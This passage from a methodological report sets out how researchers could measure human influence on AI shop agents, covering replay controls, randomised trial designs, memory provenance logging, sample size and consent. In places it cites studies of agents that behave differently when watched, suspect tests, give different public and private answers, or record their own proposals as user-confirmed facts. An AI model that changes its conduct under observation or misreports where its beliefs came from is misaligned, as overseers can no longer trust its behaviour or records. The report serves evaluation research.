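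Restarting an agent can also change what it does. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) test whether replacing one action would have saved a failed run. As a control, or "placebo", they restore the agent to the same point, repeat its original action and let it continue five times. They credit the replacement only to the extent that it does better than the placebo. For the shop, the placebo would be a restored copy with its memory intact and the same customer message. If that copy grants the discount in only three restarts out of ten, the original decision was partly luck, and a single refusal from a copy without the memory is weak evidence that the memory caused the discount.

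Shah warns that redoing an early, unimportant step can also mislead researchers. Every later step happens afresh too, so the result may change because the agent made a different decision much later. Shah looks for the last step at which trying again still changes the outcome. Suppose the discount disappears when researchers redo either the agent's greeting or its reply to the customer's final argument, but not when they redo the message that applies the discount. The reply is then the best candidate for the decisive step. Setting the model's randomness to zero doesn't reliably prevent variation between runs, because hosted models can still give different answers depending on how the provider groups requests together. A model on the researchers' own computer, running one request at a time with a fixed random seed, can repeat a run exactly.

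### Retired models and incomplete logs

Saved files are of limited use if the model that read them is no longer available. Seshadri and colleagues considered Claude 3.5 Sonnet for their study, but it had been retired in October 2025. A newer model can read an old agent's notes, but its behaviour then shows how the notes affect the new model, not the old one. To find out how much the change of model matters, researchers could follow the design of *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026), in which an old and a new model both write notes on the same histories and each reads the other's. They have to do this while both models are available. Models with downloadable weights don't have this problem, as long as someone keeps the right version.

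A faithful replay also needs the exact text the model read, which Shah lists as the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the full message history. Before changing anything, Canale and Soulis rerun every recorded action and check that each result matches the original byte for byte. They can do this because their agents work in a simulated office where the same action always has the same result.

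A real shop is less predictable, because suppliers change their prices and web pages disappear. The copy also mustn't place real orders, so researchers have to replace its tools with ones that return recorded results. But if the copy asks a supplier a question the original never asked, there is no recorded answer, just as there is no recorded customer message that fits when the copy replies differently from the original.

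The dates of the saved copies matter too. Many agents rewrite their notes as they go, so a copy of the final memory doesn't include the earlier versions. An operator who saves the agent only after noticing something strange can still erase notes and see what changes. But to rebuild the memory without one customer's messages, researchers need a copy from before that customer arrived and a record of everything the agent read afterwards.

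## How could a live deployment measure human influence?

An operator who plans the comparison before opening a shop can avoid many of these gaps. AI Digest closed the Village chat only once, for every agent, on a date it did not choose at random. A planned trial would start several identical agents on the same day and randomly choose which ones people can talk to.

### Four groups of identical agents

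Suppose a company opens 32 small shops, each with its own agent. Every agent starts with a blank memory and the same model, tools and standing instructions. The company changes nothing but the memory until the trial ends. If the provider retires the model partway through, the company has to replace it in every shop on the same day.

The company assigns eight agents at random to each of four groups. People can buy things in every shop, but the groups differ in who writes to the agent and in whether its instructions mention an audience. After a month, researchers copy each agent and give all the copies the same requests for discounts. These results are invented:

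| Group | Who writes to the agent | Notice that people are watching a live stream | Requests granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Nobody | No | 8% |
| Watched | Nobody | Yes | 10% |
| Scripted | Simulated customers | Yes | 22% |
| Open | Real people | Yes | 45% |

The notice adds 2 percentage points, conversations with simulated customers add 12, and real people add another 23. The notice might have a larger effect on an agent that is also dealing with customers. Testing this would require a fifth group that is open to people but has no notice. For a livestreamed agent, the four groups would be no stream, a stream with the chat off, a stream with scripted chat messages, and a stream with an open chat.

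Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the closest live precedent, a market for second-hand goods among 69 employees. Anthropic gave each employee a Claude agent to trade for them and ran four copies of the market in parallel. This shows that running several copies at once is feasible, but the employees couldn't talk to their agents once trading began. They could influence the agents only through an interview beforehand, which Anthropic used to write each agent's system prompt.

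*Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes a larger trial on 100 shopping sites. The trial randomly assigned visitors to one of two AI sales agents, to no agent or, on some sites, to a human. Both agents ran in the same scaffold for 153 days. This design can show how an agent changes what people buy, but the company has to randomise the agents to learn how people change them.

### Three things to randomise

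If the company randomly chooses which agents have an open channel for the whole month, the difference between the groups is the total effect of that month of contact. This includes the effect of anything people left in the agents' notes, but it doesn't show when the agents changed.

The company could also toss a coin at set intervals to decide whether each agent's channel is open or closed, which statisticians call a switchback experiment. Comparing open days with closed days shows the effect of current contact, and the first days after a closure show how quickly the effect fades. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) finds that the best interval between tosses is as long as the carried-over effect lasts, with the first and last blocks twice that length. A 60-day trial would then have 18 tosses per agent if people's influence lasts three days, but only four if it lasts ten.

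Notes can last for months, so there may be no interval long enough for their influence to fade. Researchers could restore each agent's original memory whenever its channel opens or closes, but they would then measure only what happens within each open or closed period. If they leave the memory alone, they can at least use a test from *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) to check their assumption about how long influence lasts. They should also keep the timetable secret, because customers who know it may save their requests for open days. Keeping half the agents' channels open at any time would stop a holiday or a newspaper article from affecting mainly the open days.

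Finally, the scaffold could briefly hold back randomly chosen messages. This borrows from micro-randomised trials, which researchers use to test health messages on phones. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) describes one in which each participant was randomly assigned, every morning for 112 days, to get a reminder to record their food or no reminder. A shop's scaffold might hold one message in five for half an hour.

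An agent can't reply to a message it hasn't received, so researchers need to measure something the agent does whether or not the message arrives, such as the prices it quotes to other customers in that half hour. If those customers get an average discount of 12% when a haggler's message arrives on time and 9% when the scaffold holds it, the message has an immediate effect of 3 percentage points.

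This method measures the effect of one message on an agent that has received most of the earlier ones. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) calls this an excursion from the existing schedule. An agent that has heard a month of haggling may hardly react to one more attempt, so the effect of a single message could be close to zero even if the month as a whole made the agent much more lenient. The method also provides little information about effects a week later, because the held message is eventually delivered. Measuring longer effects would require deleting some messages, which is hard to justify when real customers are waiting for an answer.

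### When customers pass messages on

All these comparisons become less reliable if people carry messages from one condition to another. A customer whose message doesn't get through may ask a colleague to send it. The agent receives the argument anyway, so the message seems to have had no effect. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) mentions a similar risk in online retail, where customers who have tried a new AI feature may share information with those who haven't.

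*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) says such spillovers are likely to make effects look smaller than they are, and recommends randomising whole networks of people who influence each other. For the shops, this could mean giving every agent in an office or neighbourhood the same condition. The agents also shouldn't share a chat or a memory, or be able to read about each other online. Otherwise, an agent in the quiet group might find a post about a discount that people won from an agent in the open group.

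Spillovers can also make the effect look too large. Suppose each of ten shops would attract 20 hagglers a week if every shop's message channel were open. If the company closes five channels and half of those shops' hagglers go to the open shops, the open shops get 30 each. The trial would overstate the effect of having every channel open.

Customers also learn over time. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) treats this as a spillover between exchanges, since users' prompts and a model's replies both affect later ones. Giving copies of the agents the same test requests each week, not just at the end of the month, would separate the customers' learning from changes in the agents.

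### Watched or addressed?

An agent can react to a silent audience only if its prompt mentions one, so the difference between the quiet and watched groups is the effect of the notice. A true notice is better than an invented one, so the company should actually stream the shops in the watched group.

Recent experiments suggest that such notices can change how models write, but provide less evidence about whether they change what models do. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates between GPT-5.2 agents, with five different notices, and measured how much more varied the agents' vocabulary became during each debate. Variety grew by an average of 24.9% when the notice said that university researchers were monitoring the agents, 20.6% when it denied this, and 17.7% when it described an audience of researchers who weren't monitoring them. Only the first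 and last of these averages differed significantly. Agents with an audience also wrote messages about 3% longer.

The paper reports a second batch of debates in which every average was within half a point of the corresponding average in the first. With only 20 debates per notice and so much variation between them, the averages from two independent batches would normally differ by a point or two. Such a close match is surprising and makes the replication less convincing.

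Every group in that experiment received a notice. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that telling human subjects nobody is watching also gives them information, and that they may doubt the claim or suspect a test. The quiet agents in the shop trial should therefore be told nothing about observation. Their instructions could include an equally long notice about something dull, such as the opening hours, to rule out an effect of the extra text.

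In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), agents in debates gave one answer in public and another off the record. Under social pressure, their public answers often moved towards the position of someone who mattered in the scenario, while their private answers often discussed how they were weighing their priorities. A shop agent might similarly offer larger discounts if it predicts that viewers will approve. Those discounts would be better evidence than the agent's statements, because the words "off the record" may prompt a model to write like someone speaking candidly.

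An agent may also disbelieve the notice. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that telling models they were dealing with real users did not effectively convince them, and that text in the style of AI researchers made them more likely to conclude they were in a test. The notice should therefore read like the rest of the shop's instructions. Some models suspect tests without any such cue. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found signs of this in 7% to 23% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. If suspicion is equally common in all four groups, it won't create a difference between them, but simulated customers who sound artificial could make it more common in the scripted group.

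### What should the record contain?

To trace a change afterwards, researchers need more than the customers' chats:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every human message, with the time it arrived and the time the agent read it | A message can't explain something the agent did before reading it |
| Every operator message and edit, with the old and new text | A correction or a new rule may look like the agent's own change |
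| Every restart, with the versions of the model and scaffold | The agent may have lost part of its context or received new software |
| Every approval and refusal, with the draft | Approvals change what outsiders see, and the agent may learn from a refusal |
| Every version of the memory, with a source label on each entry | Researchers can see when a person's words entered the notes |

An operator can make several changes in one message. On 8 June 2026, according to AI Digest, staff in the AI Village sent a message telling the agents that they could write in their memory that a goal was over. In the same message, the staff retired an agent, sorted the others into two rooms called "best" and "rest", and gave the "best" room a new goal. Researchers would have to log each change separately. They also couldn't treat later differences between the rooms as effects of the new goal, because the staff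 had chosen which models went in each room.

The company should test its logging before the trial. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with a system at IBM that lets agents learn from their own past work. In one case, an error made every task fail while the log still looked plausible. In another, the code for saving information never ran, and the team had to collect some of its results again.

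### How notes lose their sources

A source label records whether a memory entry came from a customer, an operator, a simulated user, a web page, a sales report or the agent's own reasoning. These labels are easy to attach when the agent writes an entry but hard to keep when it summarises its entries.

Suppose an agent has three entries: a customer asked for 20% off tea, a sales report showed that tea was selling slowly, and the agent concluded that regulars like discounts. It later merges them into a single rule to give regulars 20% off tea. If the program labels the new entry by who wrote it, the rule looks like the agent's own idea. If it combines the old labels, all three sources remain visible, but after many rounds of merging almost every entry may carry every label. A better record would link each new entry to the entries it replaced, so researchers could follow the rule back to the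 customer's request.

Jayaram and colleagues found that an earlier version of their own system lost this kind of information without warning. When it merged notes, it copied only a fixed list of details and dropped the rest, including the number of lessons behind each note. They now check that these counts add up to the same total before and after merging, and carry over unchanged any lesson the model leaves out. A similar check for the shop could confirm that every old entry has either a link to a new one or a record of its deletion.

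Labels can also be wrong from the start. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two personal agents stored after making proposals that their users never acknowledged. The agents recorded between 86% and 100% of the stored proposals as confirmed information or facts about the user. An investigator who trusted these entries would credit a person with the agent's own ideas. The scaffold should therefore take the label from the original message, which shows who wrote it, and not from the agent's summary.

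*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that works roughly this way. The system keeps the exact words of a conversation and requires every factual claim drawn from them to link to a supporting passage. It averaged 48.3 on a set of questions about long dialogues, compared with 40.7 for the next best system. The test measured whether the agent answered correctly, so it doesn't show how well the links would help researchers trace a person's influence.

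For measurement, the labels should be in a separate file that the agent can't read or edit. Otherwise, they could affect its behaviour or be left out of its next summary. Hidden labels wouldn't protect the agent from bad information, but visible ones might not either. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that agents acted on how confidently a memory was phrased, whatever its source, and ignored a simple tag marking the information as doubtful.

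Summarising alone can also change an agent. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 repeatedly updated its notes on 19 puzzles that it could solve every time without notes. Although it had the correct solutions at each update, its accuracy fell. An agent open to people will probably fill its context window faster than one that isn't, and so rewrite its notes more often. Some of the difference between them could then come from the extra rewriting rather than from what people wrote. To prevent this, the company could have all the agents summarise their notes at the same fixed times, and have the simulated customers write about as much as the real ones.

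### Why a thousand conversations can be worth 25

Conversations with the same agent tend to be alike because the agent brings the same notes to all of them. The within-agent correlation, $\rho$, measures how alike they are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than conversations with different agents, and 1 if they all turn out the same. With $K$ agents and $m$ conversations each, the effective sample size is

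$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K\,m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

This is the number of unrelated conversations that would give an equally precise average. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* uses the same correction for students who share a classroom. With five agents, 200 conversations each and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample is

$$\frac{1{,}000}{1 + 199 \times 0.2} \approx 25$$

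Adding conversations hardly helps, but adding agents does:

| Agents | Conversations with each | Total | Effective sample at $\rho = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 25 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 25 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 93 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 208 |

If the company decides agent by agent who has an open channel, there are only five units, one per agent, so even 25 is too many. Suppose three agents are open and two are closed, and every open agent grants more discounts than either closed one. There are ten ways to choose three agents out of five, so even if the channel made no difference, the three most generous agents would end up in the open group one time in ten. According to *Randomised and non-randomised studies*, such a comparison needs at least four units on each side to be able to reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The shop trial passes this minimum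 with eight agents per group, but it could still miss a modest effect.

Identical agents vary by chance. Jayaram and colleagues found that about 32 of 168 tasks switched between success and failure across identical runs, although the overall score barely changed.

Nobody knows what the correlation would be for shop agents. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports a similar statistic but groups repeated runs by task, so a high value means some tasks are harder than others. The shop needs the correlation for agents that started identical and then had different histories. This correlation would be close to zero on the first day and would probably rise as the agents' notes diverged, so a pilot of a few days would underestimate it.

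Human trials on this scale are possible. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes how Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to work with or without an AI agent and collected 680,676 chats. If the correlation within each worker's chats were also 0.2, those chats would provide about as much information as 3,200 unrelated ones.

A company that can afford only five agents would learn more by also randomising when channels are on and which messages are withheld. Switching channels on and off lets the company compare each agent with itself, so lasting differences between the agents matter less. Randomly withholding messages provides hundreds of assignments per agent. But the results would still describe only those five agents and their histories, and a sixth agent might have reacted differently.

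### Consent, harm and scripted customers

The employees in Project Deal volunteered to let AI agents trade for them, but Anthropic didn't tell them that it was also comparing a stronger model with a weaker one. The weaker model sold the same goods for an average of $2.68 less and paid $2.45 more when buying, and the people it represented didn't seem to notice. Nobody lost money, because Anthropic carried out only the trades from a market where everyone had the stronger model. A shop can't protect its customers this way, since they pay before the trial is over.

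The company should therefore tell customers that they are dealing with an AI agent in an experiment, that it records their messages and that some messages may arrive late. The notice should be the same in all the shops and shouldn't mention leniency, because people who know what researchers are measuring may push harder or hold back. Customers should also be able to leave the study and have their messages deleted. If each of the agent's notes linked to its sources, the company could find and remove what the agent had written about those customers, although this would also change the agent partway through the trial.

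The scaffold should immediately deliver urgent messages, such as a customer's report of an allergic reaction or a double charge, so the measured effects would apply only to less urgent messages. Staff must also be able to stop an agent that is cheating customers or spending too much. They should use the same rules for every group and log each intervention, because open agents will probably need more corrections. If staff reverse every bad deal within an hour, the trial measures how people influence agents that are closely supervised.

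Scripted customers avoid most of these risks, but they are gentler than people and can give an agent misleading feedback. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a real user who asked for a YouTube channel package, including a logo and a banner. In two simulated versions of the conversation, one agent delivered files and the other delivered only prompts for making the images, but the simulated user responded to both with similar approval. An agent that takes notes on its customers' reactions would learn from such a user that both results were equally good.

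Scripts can also leave out groups of customers. Seshadri and colleagues also found that among Americans aged 55 and over, a shopping agent succeeded in 52.1% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. If all the scripts use standard English, the scripted agents will rarely face the misunderstandings and complaints that some real customers would bring. Part of the difference between the scripted and open groups would then come from who the customers were, even if none tried to influence the agent. Basing the scripts on conversations from a small open pilot, with customers' permission, would make the two groups more comparable.
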